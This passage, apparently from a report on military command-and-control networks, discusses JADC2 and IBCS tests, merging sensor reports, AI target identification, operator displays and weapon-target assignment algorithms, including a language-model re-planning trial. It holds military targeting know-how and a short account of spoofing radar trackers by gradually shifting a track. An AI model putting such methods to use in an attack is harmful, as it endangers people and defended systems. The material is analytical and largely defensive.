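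How much those seconds matter depends on the target. In a hypothetical case, an enemy truck is driving at 10 metres per second and a shell takes 90 seconds to arrive. The truck moves 12.9 kilometres before the shell lands if processing takes 20 minutes, but only 1.1 kilometres if it takes 20 seconds. Giving the commander another 30 seconds to look at the picture lets the truck move 300 metres further, but the whole process is still about nine times faster than before. A parked air defence launcher may not move at all in that time. Most of the gain comes from removing the telephone calls and retyping, so the Army could keep nearly all of it while giving the commander longer to decide.

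Roque (2020), who watched the 23 September demonstration for Janes, wrote that the Army appeared to have reached its 20-second goal, but also saw several misfires. Observers began to ask whether the network was a single point of failure. The targets were mock-ups, and engineers rewrote software every night. Murray himself spoke of "very immature technologies". He also expected JADC2 to be narrower than the slogan of connecting all sensors to all shooters, because an enemy would restrict bandwidth.

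### The Army's Integrated Battle Command System

The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) is the air defence network most technically similar to CEC. It connects different types of radars and launchers, so soldiers can fire a Patriot missile at a target that radars outside the battery are tracking.

In July 2021, soldiers at White Sands used IBCS against two drones imitating cruise missiles. One drone jammed the radars while the other flew towards the assets the soldiers were defending. The soldiers tracked both, identified the second as the threat and destroyed it with a PAC-3, the newer type of Patriot interceptor. Their data came from a Marine Corps radar, two Army Sentinel radars, a Patriot radar and two Air Force F-35s, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) Flight Test* (2021). The Army counted this as the eighth success in eight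 flight tests.

According to Aviation Week's *F-35 Teams Up With PAC-3 For Cruise Missile Kill*, new software translated signals from CEC for IBCS, which allowed the Army to receive data from the Marine Corps radar. This Patriot shot with CEC in the network came 27 years after a Patriot unit used the separate display in 1994.

Soldiers used IBCS for ten months during the operational tests that followed. Its maker, Northrop Grumman, reported that in two flight tests they intercepted a fast ballistic missile and, under heavy jamming, two more imitation cruise missiles (Defence Industry Europe, *Northrop Grumman’s IBCS ready for fielding, connecting the battlespace*). The company had already been promoting IBCS as the core of the Army's contribution to JADC2 (Breaking Defense, 2021). The tests are good evidence that engineers can extend a fire-control network across several services, but much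 weaker evidence for JADC2 as a whole, because IBCS is limited to aircraft and missiles, the kind of target CEC was built for.

### A minimum version and an audit

In February 2024 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced that the Pentagon had a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2. Demarest (2024) reports in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* that it came out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments. In these trials, held about every three months, headquarters try out new ways of combining live data. Officials said that the new capability tied together existing software and data feeds. They also said that the combatant commands, which run American operations around the world, were using it, but did not say exactly where. They described a better information system for headquarters, which is much less than the ability to guide one service's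 missile with another's radar.

Fourteen months later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a critical review. By then the Pentagon had given up the original goal of connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely viewed it as unrealistic and unhelpful. Connecting sensors to shooters, the idea that CJADC2 had inherited from CEC, was no longer its main purpose. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) summarises briefings in which the coordinating team listed "Primarily sensor-to-shooter" among the things CJADC2 is not.

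In October 2024 the team had instead defined 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, including tracking targets persistently across domains, generating courses of action and selecting the best, and managing authorities such as rules of engagement. GAO saw this as progress but found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding investments or measuring whether they brought the goal closer. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their own projects contributed.

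Many of the obstacles had little to do with AI. In operations centres, analysts still read data from one system and typed it into another, known as "swivel chair" analysis. Contractors' proprietary interfaces kept programs from connecting, and officials feared becoming dependent on the one company that supplied the experiments' AI software. Classification caused some of the longest delays. Officials mentioned a database that was critical to cooperation with Australia and Britain but was marked off-limits to all foreigners. Even where the United States has data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, it cannot put them on the same network unless they also have an agreement with each other.

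The effect was large where headquarters did join their data. U.S. Central Command reported a tenfold increase in the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. A targeting team of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation, and officials thought that advanced AI might raise this to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. "Processed" need not mean attacked. If 20 people (an invented number) were on duty at any time and divided the work equally, each would have just under six minutes per target, compared with almost nine hours at the old rate. At 5,000 targets a day, the team would have to leave most of the checking to the software.

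GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework, share the lessons of its experiments and deal with the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed to the last two but only partly to the first, because it expected an existing process for managing groups of related programmes to serve the same purpose. The services meanwhile continued to build their own systems. In June 2026 the Army was planning to link two divisions by the end of the year through its Next Generation Command and Control project, with the defence company Anduril leading the work (Williams, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*, 2026). Testing had begun to adapt to the wider aim, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the Pentagon's testers had taken a leading role in coordinating assessments of kill chains that cross service boundaries.

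### China's counterpart and the nuclear link

China has a similar concept, called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. The Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, as summarised by Demarest (2024) in *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*, describes a network of command, communications, computing and surveillance systems. Chinese forces would use it to find an opponent's weaknesses and quickly coordinate fire against them. Demarest calls it China's version of CJADC2 "or a countermeasure". It can be both, since the American network would be an obvious target. This description of a rival's plans comes from a department that was asking Congress for more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in 2025. If it is accurate, each side is speeding up partly because it expects the other to do so.

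The 2022 strategy also proposed to connect JADC2 with nuclear command and control, the system that links the President to the nuclear forces. The public summary has only one sentence on this, which says the two will be integrated "where appropriate". Hoehn's description of the Pentagon's network research suggests one way this could be done. Software can divide the same radios and cables into separate virtual networks, each with its own priority and protection, and nuclear command could use one of them. Sharing equipment would not give anyone new authority to order a nuclear strike, but it could make an attack harder to interpret. An enemy who jammed the network to stop conventional missiles might also disrupt nuclear communications, and the President would have to judge which the enemy had intended.

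### What remains of the conditions for CEC

CEC belonged to one service, which could order its ships to use the same equipment and algorithms. JADC2 has to work across all the services, 11 combatant commands, 18 intelligence organisations and a changing group of allies. The coordinating team can write requirements, but GAO found that the team could not resolve disputes over classification and that the services tend to put their own programmes first. IBCS falls between the two, since the Army runs the network and other services supply some of the data.

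The number of participants has grown too. CEC's 2001 stress test had 11, or 55 possible pairs, and every processor handled all the data. GAO expects full command and control in a contested area to require links among hundreds of critical systems. With 300 systems, there would be 44,850 possible pairs. Sending everything to everyone is impossible at that scale, so people or programs must select what each user receives. A shooter may then lack a report showing that the target is friendly, even though someone else on the network has it.

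JADC2 also has no data link of its own, whereas CEC's uses narrow beams and synchronised clocks. JADC2 relies on many radios and satellites, often joined by gateways that translate between them, and Hoehn warns that gateways may not use the best-protected signals. A message through a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, 35,800 kilometres up, takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and down, during which a missile flying at 300 metres per second moves 72 metres. Engineers can correct for a delay that is constant and known, but the lag in the 2020 rehearsal varied with the traffic.

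Classification makes it harder to determine sensor errors, which CEC used to weight measurements. Agencies often classify data to protect the way they obtained it, so an officer may receive a target's position without learning whether it came from a fresh radar image or an intercepted radio call. The software that combines the reports may lack this information too. Two reports that seem to confirm each other might have the same source.

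Some weapons must still be able to accept outside data. The PAC-3 shot shows that engineers can meet this requirement across services when they build the connections beforehand. Elsewhere, JADC2 avoids the requirement by sending orders and coordinates to a crew, as FIRESTORM did, instead of guidance to a missile in flight. This is easier to arrange and lets the crew object, but the crew may know nothing about the target beyond what the message contains.

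Last, CEC dealt only with objects in the air. The targets at Yuma included tanks and air defence launchers on the ground, and JADC2 is also meant to cover ships, satellites and computer networks. No transponder distinguishes an enemy truck from a civilian one, and at Yuma the Army used Prometheus to identify targets.

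## Merging sensor reports and identifying targets with AI

An officer on a joint network might receive four reports about what could be a single aircraft: a radar measurement from a ship, a satellite photograph, the bearing of an intercepted signal, and a finished track from another service's computer. The photograph may identify the aircraft but be ten minutes old, while the radar measurement is fresh and precise but reveals little about identity. CEC built its composite tracks from radar measurements whose errors its engineers knew. Joint networks also have to combine reports into tracks, a process called track fusion, but the errors and ages of their reports vary and are sometimes unknown.

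Software usually merges sensor reports in three steps. It converts every report to the same time and coordinates, works out which reports concern the same object, and combines the reports on each object into one track. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data Can Improve* (2026) describes these steps for connected cars.

### Weighting by accuracy

Combining is the easiest step to write down. Suppose that two radars measure the range to a target at the same moment. One reads 20,000 metres with a standard error (the typical size of its mistakes) of 10 metres, and the other reads 20,040 metres with a standard error of 30. If the errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the standard errors:

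w₁ = (1/10²) / (1/10² + 1/30²) = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.1

The merged range is 0.9 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 20,040 = 20,004 metres. Its standard error is 1/√(1/10² + 1/30²), or about 9.5 metres, slightly less than the 10 metres of the better radar alone.

The weights also depend on the age of each reading. If the better reading is five seconds old and the software's estimate of the target's speed is accurate only to within 10 metres per second, projecting the reading to the present adds 50 metres of uncertainty. The reading's standard error grows to √(10² + 50²), about 51 metres, and its weight falls from 0.9 to about 0.26.

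All this assumes that both reports concern the same object, which is often the harder problem. In 2002 CEC processed only radar and IFF data, and Grant wanted to add intercepted radar emissions because they help to identify aircraft. *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* explains that the Navy's standard shipboard receiver was too inaccurate to match those emissions to radar tracks confidently in real time. With an assumed error of one degree, a bearing on an aircraft 100 kilometres away could be off by 1.7 kilometres to either side. If a fighter and an airliner are flying a kilometre apart, the software may attach the fighter's radar signal to the airliner, and everyone who later uses that track will receive the wrong identification.

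### Counting the same report twice

Suppose a command post receives one radar report with a standard error of 10 metres directly, and again inside a track built by another service. If the software treats the two as independent, it calculates an error of 10/√2, or 7.1 metres, although the second copy adds no information. If the report arrives by four routes, the calculated error falls to 5 metres. In a network whose members share finished tracks, a ship can receive its own report back, and its software can count it as confirmation.

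The false precision then makes it harder to match new readings to the track. Trackers commonly reject any reading too far from the target's expected position, for example more than three standard errors away. If a track's error is correctly stated as 10 metres, the tracker would accept a new reading of the same quality up to 42 metres away (3 × √(10² + 10²)). If the track's error is understated as 5 metres, the limit shrinks to 34 metres. The tracker would then reject a genuine reading 38 metres away, and might start a second track for an aircraft that does not exist.

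Often the reports are only partly dependent, as when two analysts study different photographs from one satellite. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for this. If k reports are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, together they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent reports. Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5, and however many more arrive, the total never reaches 2.

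The same mistake inflates confidence in an identity. If the odds that a track is hostile are even, and a source that is right 65 per cent of the time calls it hostile, the officer should then be 65 per cent sure. If three copies of that report arrive and the software counts them separately, the figure rises to 86 per cent. The copies themselves may not reveal the problem. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026), a study of robots that work with people, argues that the numbers in two reports cannot in general show whether to count them separately, so someone has to supply the reports' origin.

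### Fusing reports of unknown origin

Covariance intersection is a cautious method for cases where nobody knows how far two estimates depend on each other. For a single quantity such as range, it computes the merged error σ from

1/σ² = w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂²

where w is a number between 0 and 1, usually the one that makes the merged error smallest. Because the two weights add up to one, the method never counts the same information in full twice. Two copies of the 10-metre report give an error of 10 metres whatever the value of w. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through a similar case and says that the method "correctly refuses to claim a precision gain".

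Covariance intersection does not improve on the better of the two range readings at the start. The error is smallest when w = 1, which keeps the 10-metre reading and ignores the other. The method helps more when sensors have different strengths. Suppose one radar locates a target to within 10 metres east–west but only 100 metres north–south, and another, looking from a different side, does the reverse. Covariance intersection then gives an error of about 14 metres in each direction. Ordinary weighting would give about 10 metres, but only if the errors were independent.

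*State Estimation* (2026) criticises covariance intersection as pessimistic, because it treats all its sources as completely correlated and cannot exploit any independent information they contain. The extra few metres of estimated error could leave a good track below fire-control quality. Covariance intersection also doesn't guard against a source that understates its own error, only against unknown dependence between sources.

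Keeping a record of where each report came from avoids much of the pessimism. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends exchanging the new information in each measurement where possible, instead of complete estimates, and checking whether actual errors are as small as the software estimates. *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (Draves, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Colorado and Lockheed Martin, describes a satellite network designed on this principle. Every measurement carries the number of the sensor track it belongs to. Processing stations compare lists of these numbers, delete duplicates, and revise their past estimates when a measurement arrives late. In a simulation where ten satellites watched a cluster of aircraft, two stations working this way produced the same tracks as one central station.

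A joint network can copy this only if every participant passes on the numbers, which classification may prevent.

The same problem arises when language models combine written reports. Developers advertise such models for drafting military briefings, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 invented cases, each with six reports from two sources. When the prompt stated exactly how dependent the reports were, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in almost every case. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three identical copies of a report nearly as much weight as three separate reports.

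For 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues then replaced the exact figures with verbal descriptions of the dependence between the reports. With these descriptions, Opus matched the answer based on full information in 319 cases and Sol in 435. An intelligence officer would rarely have even a verbal description. Telling the models to count each source once did not solve the problem either, because the two strongest models then discarded good evidence when the reports were independent.

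### Matching reports to tracks with machine learning

When two aircraft cross paths, tracking software must match each radar echo to the right aircraft. Older programs either pick the most likely match at once or keep several possible matches until later measurements can rule some out. The number of possible matches grows quickly when many aircraft are close together. A neural network can learn to do the matching from examples.

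In *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking*, Liu and Dai (2026) tested such a network, called CNSF, on simulated targets in three settings. In the easiest, the sensor detected each target 95 per cent of the time and produced an average of 5 false detections per frame. In the hardest, it detected each target 85 per cent of the time and averaged 15 false detections. The scores below combine position errors with penalties for missed and false targets, so lower is better.

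| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean | Milliseconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNSF (learned) | 0.166 | 0.828 | 1.652 | 0.882 | 31 |
| Track-MT3 (learned) | 0.609 | 0.990 | 1.680 | 1.093 | 117 |
| PMBM (statistical) | 0.270 | 0.982 | 1.945 | 1.066 | 81 |
| δ-GLMB (statistical) | 0.250 | 0.998 | 2.034 | 1.094 | 1,615 |
| Multiple hypothesis tracking (statistical) | 0.576 | 1.601 | 2.579 | 1.585 | 89 |

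CNSF had the best score in every setting and was the fastest. Liu and Dai were fair to the statistical methods in giving them the simulation's true parameters, but they also capped how many possible matches those methods could keep. CNSF was trained on targets generated from the same three settings, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would perform against kinds of manoeuvre or clutter absent from its training. In the hard setting, it missed slightly more targets than Track-MT3 and reported slightly more false ones. It still scored better there because it located targets more accurately, which matters less to a crew than knowing whether a target exists.

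Machine learning can also help detect targets before there are any reports to match. In *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar*, Sweeney, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked with Australia's defence science organisation on finding small targets among radar echoes from waves. They compared a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with a standard detector that adjusts its threshold to the surrounding clutter. Both fed the same tracker in 100 simulated runs at each of three signal strengths, and the transformer gave lower errors at every strength. With the weakest targets, the standard detector rarely found all three vessels. When there were no targets, the transformer produced no fewer false tracks than the standard detector. Processing 50 radar images took 82 seconds with the transformer, compared with 63 seconds with the standard detector.

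### Estimating identity and intent

Other programs try to infer an aircraft's type and its pilot's intent, because a precise location does not show whether the aircraft is hostile. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, did this using movement and radar reflection, with funding from India's Aeronautical Development Agency. They simulated 500 flights for each of eight types, including bombers, airliners, fighters and missiles. Three classifiers separately classified each second of flight, with accuracies of 74 to 81 per cent, and a fusion rule combined their outputs with one another and over time. The combined output was 88 per cent accurate for type, compared with 85 per cent for a standard fusion rule, and 93 per cent accurate for intent.

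Those figures include answers of "bomber or airliner", which Bhutia and colleagues counted as correct for either aircraft. They allowed this answer because the program confused the two, which in the simulation fly at the same 75 to 105 metres per second, well below an airliner's real cruising speed. This is an honest way to express doubt, but a crew most needs to know which of the two the aircraft is. The next stage treats "bomber or airliner" as a medium threat. If such an aircraft heads for the observer, the rules allow it to be labelled hostile, whereas a recognised airliner on the same course could be labelled suspicious at worst.

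The program also estimates something narrower than "intent". Bhutia and colleagues labelled a flight as attacking if it met geometric conditions, such as closing the distance and pointing at the observer, and then gave the program measures of those same conditions. Its 93 per cent accuracy shows that it can reproduce these rules from simulated data, but a lost airliner might satisfy them as well as an attacker would.

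Image recognition avoids some of this difficulty, because a photograph can show whether a vehicle carries a launcher. Grant expected something similar from high-resolution radar, which can measure the main parts of an aircraft. The radar's accuracy depends on the viewing angle, so sharing views from several ships greatly raises the chance of identifying the aircraft type correctly. Fusion here adds evidence that no single sensor has, instead of refining a position that one radar had already measured well.

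### Research and fielded systems

The four tracking and classification papers above all report simulation results, and none reports use on an operational ship or aircraft. One obstacle, according to *NavEYE* (2026), a study of uncrewed surface vessels, is that deep-learning methods for matching radar tracks to ships' identity broadcasts need so much labelled data and computing power that they are hard to run aboard in real time.

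Much less is public about fielded systems. CEC has weighted radar measurements at sea since the 1990s, and Aegis crews classify tracks with written doctrine. Software that recognises objects in images is closer to use than the learned trackers, as the Army's trials with Prometheus showed. Palantir, a data-analysis company, says that its MetaConstellation platform merges satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-broadcast data and finds objects in images. Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often repeat such marketing without scrutiny, and that secrecy forces outsiders to guess at the workings of many military systems.

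Legal requirements may also rule out some methods before technical ones do. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, argued in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that commanders cannot rely on programs that are unable to justify a target, because commanders are responsible for complying with the law. He also reported that one study rejected a simple classifier, naïve Bayes, because it treats speed, altitude and heading as independent. This is another form of double counting, since altitude and speed are partly the same clue if most aircraft flying high also fly fast.

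### From several sources to one symbol

A watchstander who doubts a track can compare the radar picture with the IFF reply, the radio and the flight schedule, and may notice that they disagree. A fused display shows the watchstander one symbol with a label and perhaps a score, such as "hostile, 90 per cent".

A score of 90 per cent is calibrated if about nine in ten of the tracks that receive it are hostile. A score calibrated in one place may not be calibrated in another. A hypothetical classifier might recognise 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others. If half the aircraft in its tests were hostile, 95 per cent of its alarms were right. Over a busy strait where one aircraft in a hundred is hostile, only 16 per cent of its alarms would be right, although its error rates are the same. If the display still reads "95 per cent", the crew cannot tell from the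 screen that the figure is wrong.

A single score also hides disagreement. Two sensors that both put the chance of hostility at 70 per cent have the same average as one at 95 and another at 45, but an officer would want to look into the second pair before firing. Fusion programs discard contrary evidence in other ways too:

- CNSF combines the possible positions of a target into one average, and Liu and Dai name this as its main weakness when the ambiguity lasts.
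- In the satellite simulation, fewer than 80 per cent of the sensor tracks contributed to the final picture. Discarding the confusing ones kept most tracks clean, but one target lost so many that its estimated position drifted.
- The program of Bhutia and colleagues drops everything it has accumulated about intent when new evidence conflicts with it too strongly. There was a reason for this, because standard fusion clung to early evidence and cut accuracy from 93 to 85 per cent.

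An enemy can exploit the same systems by feeding them false readings. *SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025) describes three ways to deceive a radar tracker: inventing aircraft, showing a mirror image of a real aircraft, and gradually shifting a real aircraft's apparent position. The gradual shift is hard to detect because each false reading is close to the last. For instance, if a tracker accepts readings within 30 metres of its prediction, an enemy who adds 5 metres a second can pull the track 300 metres away in a minute. Le and Le propose comparing radar with aircraft position broadcasts and warning the operator when they disagree. That works only if fusion does not hide the disagreement. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that their own method does not model deception.

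### Whether confidence scores help

Experiments on showing people a machine's confidence have given mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing confidence levels significantly improved users' performance, though some participants were unsure whether to trust the levels. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, found that confidence information did not improve accuracy, decision time or workload, but that showing people more of how the automation had reached its advice did help. Some earlier studies found that graded warnings helped people who were busy with another task, which is closer to the situation of a watchstander under attack.

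*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a likely explanation in its review of an experiment where confidence scores failed to improve decisions. The participants struggled with the same cases as the AI, so a low score gave them reason to be careful but no better basis for deciding. A watchstander who sees "hostile, 60 per cent" and has no other evidence to consult is in the same position, and must either accept the machine's advice by default, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject it on a hunch.

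Rejecting a system's advice can also make things worse. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments in which people used a simulated recognition system to help them compare faces. An accurate system improved their performance, but they still did worse than the system alone because they overruled some of its correct answers and missed some of its errors. In face matching, the person and the system work from the same two pictures, whereas in air defence a ship's officer may have information that the software lacks, such as that a friendly strike is due back.

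### What an operator needs to see

The case for fusion is still strong. A crew comparing sources by hand also counts reports twice, forgets how old they are and makes mistakes under pressure, and it has no time to compare five screens when a sea-skimming missile is approaching. Grant cites modelling which found that adding air defence sensors to a region without networking them makes the shared picture less clear. Good fusion removes duplicate tracks and does the calculations, so people can spend their time on the few tracks that need judgement.

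For that to happen, the display has to let them check the label against something. CEC's sensor display was a start, since it showed which radars were contributing to a track. A network that also merges images, intercepts and other services' tracks would need to show more:

- the number of independent sources behind the label, as distinct from the number of reports
- the age of each piece of evidence, and the size of its error if anyone knows it
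- the strongest evidence against the label, and the next most likely identity
- any sensor that is faulty, jammed or switched off
- a warning when the target or the surroundings are unlike those in the program's tests.

The display should show the state of the sensors, because an unnoticed IFF fault like Gettysburg's can make friendly aircraft seem more likely to be hostile. Suppose that one track in a hundred is hostile, that hostile aircraft never answer IFF, and that friendly ones fail to answer 2 per cent of the time. With a working receiver, a missing reply raises the chance that a track is hostile from 1 to 34 per cent. With a failed receiver, the chance stays at 1 per cent, but a fusion program that does not account for the fault would still show 34 per cent.

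The order in which people see information may also matter. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public identified an aircraft before receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. A crew with minutes to spare could follow the same procedure, which would preserve at least one opinion that the software had not influenced. When there are only seconds, an officer can read perhaps one extra line, and the most useful one is probably the best reason to think the target is friendly.

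## Pairing weapons with targets by software

Once a crew knows which objects on its display are hostile, someone has to decide which weapon to use against which target. Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem, and Alan Manne gave it its standard form in *Operations Research* in 1958. They had been studying it for decades by the 1990s, when CEC's engineers were still planning for the network to recommend which ship should fire.

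### The assignment problem

The problem is to choose the numbers xᵢⱼ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

- i numbers the targets, and j numbers the weapons.
- Vᵢ is the value of target i, which expresses how important it is to destroy it.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon j destroys target i if a crew fires it at that target.
- xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon j goes to target i and 0 if it does not. Each weapon can go to only one target.
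- Σᵢ means adding up over all the targets, and Πⱼ means multiplying over all the weapons.

Since 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that target i survives weapon j, the product is the chance that it survives every weapon sent against it, if the misses are independent. A weapon sent elsewhere has an exponent of zero, so its factor is 1 and doesn't change the product. Multiplying the product by Vᵢ gives the target's expected remaining value.

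In an invented example, two targets are worth 10 each. Weapon A destroys target 1 with probability 0.9 and target 2 with probability 0.8. Weapon B destroys target 1 with probability 0.8 and target 2 with probability 0.2. The table shows the expected target value that survives each assignment, first with these values and then with target 2 worth only 1.

| Weapon A goes to | Weapon B goes to | Left if target 2 is worth 10 | Left if target 2 is worth 1 |
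|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | Target 2 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Target 2 | Target 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Target 1 | Target 1 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Target 2 | Target 2 | 11.6 | 10.16 |

Weapon A is the best one against target 1, but sending it there leaves weapon B with a target it will probably miss. Swapping their targets cuts the value left from 9 to 4. The best shooter for one target is therefore not always the best for the force, which is a strong argument for choosing weapons across a network instead of ship by ship.

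If target 2 is worth only 1, the best plan sends both weapons to target 1. Once the value of target 2 passes 2.25, the plan abruptly changes and sends target 2 the better weapon. As with DARPA's ACK software, whoever sets the values has made much of the decision.

With n targets and m weapons, there are nᵐ ways to assign each weapon to a target. Two of each give four ways, ten of each give 10 billion, and twenty of each give about 10²⁶. A computer that checked a billion assignments a second would need ten seconds for ten of each and more than three billion years for twenty of each.

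In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem of assigning weapons to targets is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and finding one would also provide a fast way to solve thousands of other hard problems. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so it does not rule out methods that are quick on most cases or that usually come close to the best answer.

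### How programs search for an assignment

Branch and bound, an exact method, guarantees the best answer without checking every assignment, because it rules out whole groups at once. Suppose a program has already found the assignment in the example that leaves a value of 4, and next considers sending A to target 1. Even if B could attack both targets at the same time, which is impossible, the value left would be 0.2 + 8 = 8.2. Since this is more than 4, the program can discard every assignment that sends A to target 1. In a large problem, one such test may eliminate billions of assignments, but the time needed can still grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

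Autenrieb and Ostermann explain in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) that exact programs can also obey fixed restrictions, such as how many missiles a launcher can fire or which weapons can reach which targets. The problem becomes much easier if each target gets exactly one weapon. The Hungarian method (1955) then finds the best answer in time that grows with the cube of the number of weapons, so ten times as many weapons take about a thousand times as long. But either a single computer needs all the data or every ship needs an identical copy.

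Greedy methods repeatedly take whichever step helps most at that moment. In the example, sending A to target 1 removes 9 points of value and the next best steps remove 8, so a greedy program starts there. It then assigns B to what is left and ends with 9 points remaining instead of 4. The method is very fast and often does well, but it never revises an earlier step.

Auctions can avoid that mistake by putting a price on each target. In a common version, a program bids on behalf of each weapon:

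1. A gains 9 from target 1 and 8 from target 2, so its program bids 1, the difference, for target 1.
2. B would still gain 7 from target 1 after paying that price, but only 2 from target 2. Its program raises the price of target 1 by 5, to 6.
3. A would now gain only 3 from target 1, so its program switches to target 2.

The auction ends with the best assignment, and neither program needs the other weapon's probabilities, so ships can run auctions among themselves without a central computer. Autenrieb and Ostermann caution that decentralised auctions do not guarantee the best assignment, though they usually give a good one, and that their performance depends on how well the ships are connected.

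Other programs improve a rough answer by trial and error. Genetic algorithms, for example, keep a collection of assignments, combine the better ones and make random changes.

A neural network can also learn to pair weapons with targets from simulated battles or earlier decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control of Air Power* (Voke, 2019), a paper by a US Air Force major, uses a pairing network as its main example of how to build military AI. A trained network produces pairings quickly, but Autenrieb and Ostermann point out that learned methods need a great deal of training data and are hard to interpret, which limits their use where safety is critical. The network also still depends on target values, which are built into the score that its trainers used to reward good results, where an officer cannot easily find and change them.

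### A method for ships without a central computer

With support from Australia's defence science organisation, Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) developed an auction in *Distributed Marginal Return* for ships, aircraft or missile batteries that must agree among themselves which weapons to assign to which targets. Simple auctions allow only one weapon per target, because the combined benefit of two weapons aimed at the same target is not the sum of their separate benefits. If two missiles each have a 0.8 chance of destroying a target worth 10 points, each alone would remove 8 points on average, but together they would remove 9.6, not 16.

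Their method deals with this in rounds. Each ship's software lists every change to one of its own weapons' assignments that would reduce the total, which includes the cost of the weapons and the value of the surviving targets. The ships exchange these lists. Every ship's software then accepts the most useful change, deletes all others that involve the same weapon or target, and repeats this until the combined list is empty. Since all ships apply the same rules to the same list, they reach the same assignment, much as CEC ships reached the same picture. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the benefits of the accepted changes add up exactly, because no two changes affect the same target.

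In 100 random cases with 1 to 30 targets and up to 15 ships, each carrying up to 10 weapons, the method usually had a better assignment after one exchange of messages than two older methods reached after three to six. In 100 small cases, with at most five targets and nine weapons, the best possible assignment could also be calculated, and the method's median result was almost identical to it after one or two exchanges. Fewer exchanges save time and give an enemy fewer radio signals to locate.

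The method can do poorly in some cases even when its median result is good, as the worked example shows. If A and B are on different ships and cost nothing to fire, the first round sends A to target 1 and B to target 2, which leaves 9. Only swapping their targets would improve this, but the method changes one weapon at a time. Moving A alone would leave 11.6 and moving B alone 10.2, so the software stops at 9. Mammadov and colleagues state that their method can settle at such a point, and their results suggest that this rarely makes the result much worse in random cases.

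Each ship has to wait for the lists of all the others, so one ship that is jammed by an enemy or keeping radio silence could hold up the rest. Mammadov and colleagues also assume that a ship need not know how many others there are, in which case its software cannot detect when the last list has arrived. A fielded version would need a time limit and a rule for what to do when it expires.

### Re-planning as the battle changes

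The formula describes a single moment. In a battle, missiles miss, new targets appear and radars lose track of old ones, so the software has to solve the problem repeatedly. Checking the result of one shot before firing the next can save many missiles. If two missiles each have a 0.8 chance of hitting, firing both at once leaves the target a 4 per cent chance of survival. Firing the second only if the first misses leaves the same 4 per cent chance but uses 1.2 missiles on average instead of 2. However, this takes longer, and a ship that detects an incoming missile late may have time for only one salvo.

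Constant re-planning can also make a plan unstable. If two assignments are almost equally good, small errors in the tracks may make the software switch back and forth between them. Programmers can discourage this with a penalty for switching, but someone also has to choose the size of that penalty.

According to Autenrieb and Ostermann, assignment programs typically update their plans every one or two seconds. An officer who spends ten seconds checking a plan would therefore approve one that the software had already revised five to ten times. The software could freeze the plan during the check, but the plan might go out of date. Otherwise, the officer must approve in advance the rules for changing the plan.

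*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a Naval Postgraduate School study (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), simulated dividing decisions between people and AI according to the time available. People decided when a threat left plenty of time, AI assisted them when there was less, and the system became fully automatic when there was very little. This rule is sensible for a missile whose identity is beyond doubt, and it is directly relevant to missile defences such as Golden Dome. But an aircraft that appears suddenly at close range leaves little time and may also be hard to identify, so a rule based only on time would take the decision away from people when they have most reason to doubt its identification.

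Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center tried using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, for the re-planning. They hoped it would weigh distance, timing and each target's importance according to the situation, without a fixed formula. At each update, a program sent the model the positions, speeds and priorities as text and asked which interceptor should go to which target. The model took one to two seconds to answer. A conventional program took over after repeated errors or a timeout.

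In the one simulated case that Autenrieb and Ostermann reported, ten interceptors defended three sites against ten targets that flew straight. The interceptors destroyed all ten targets within 290 seconds. Their paper describes the performance of conventional methods on the same case as "similar or comparable" but gives no figures.

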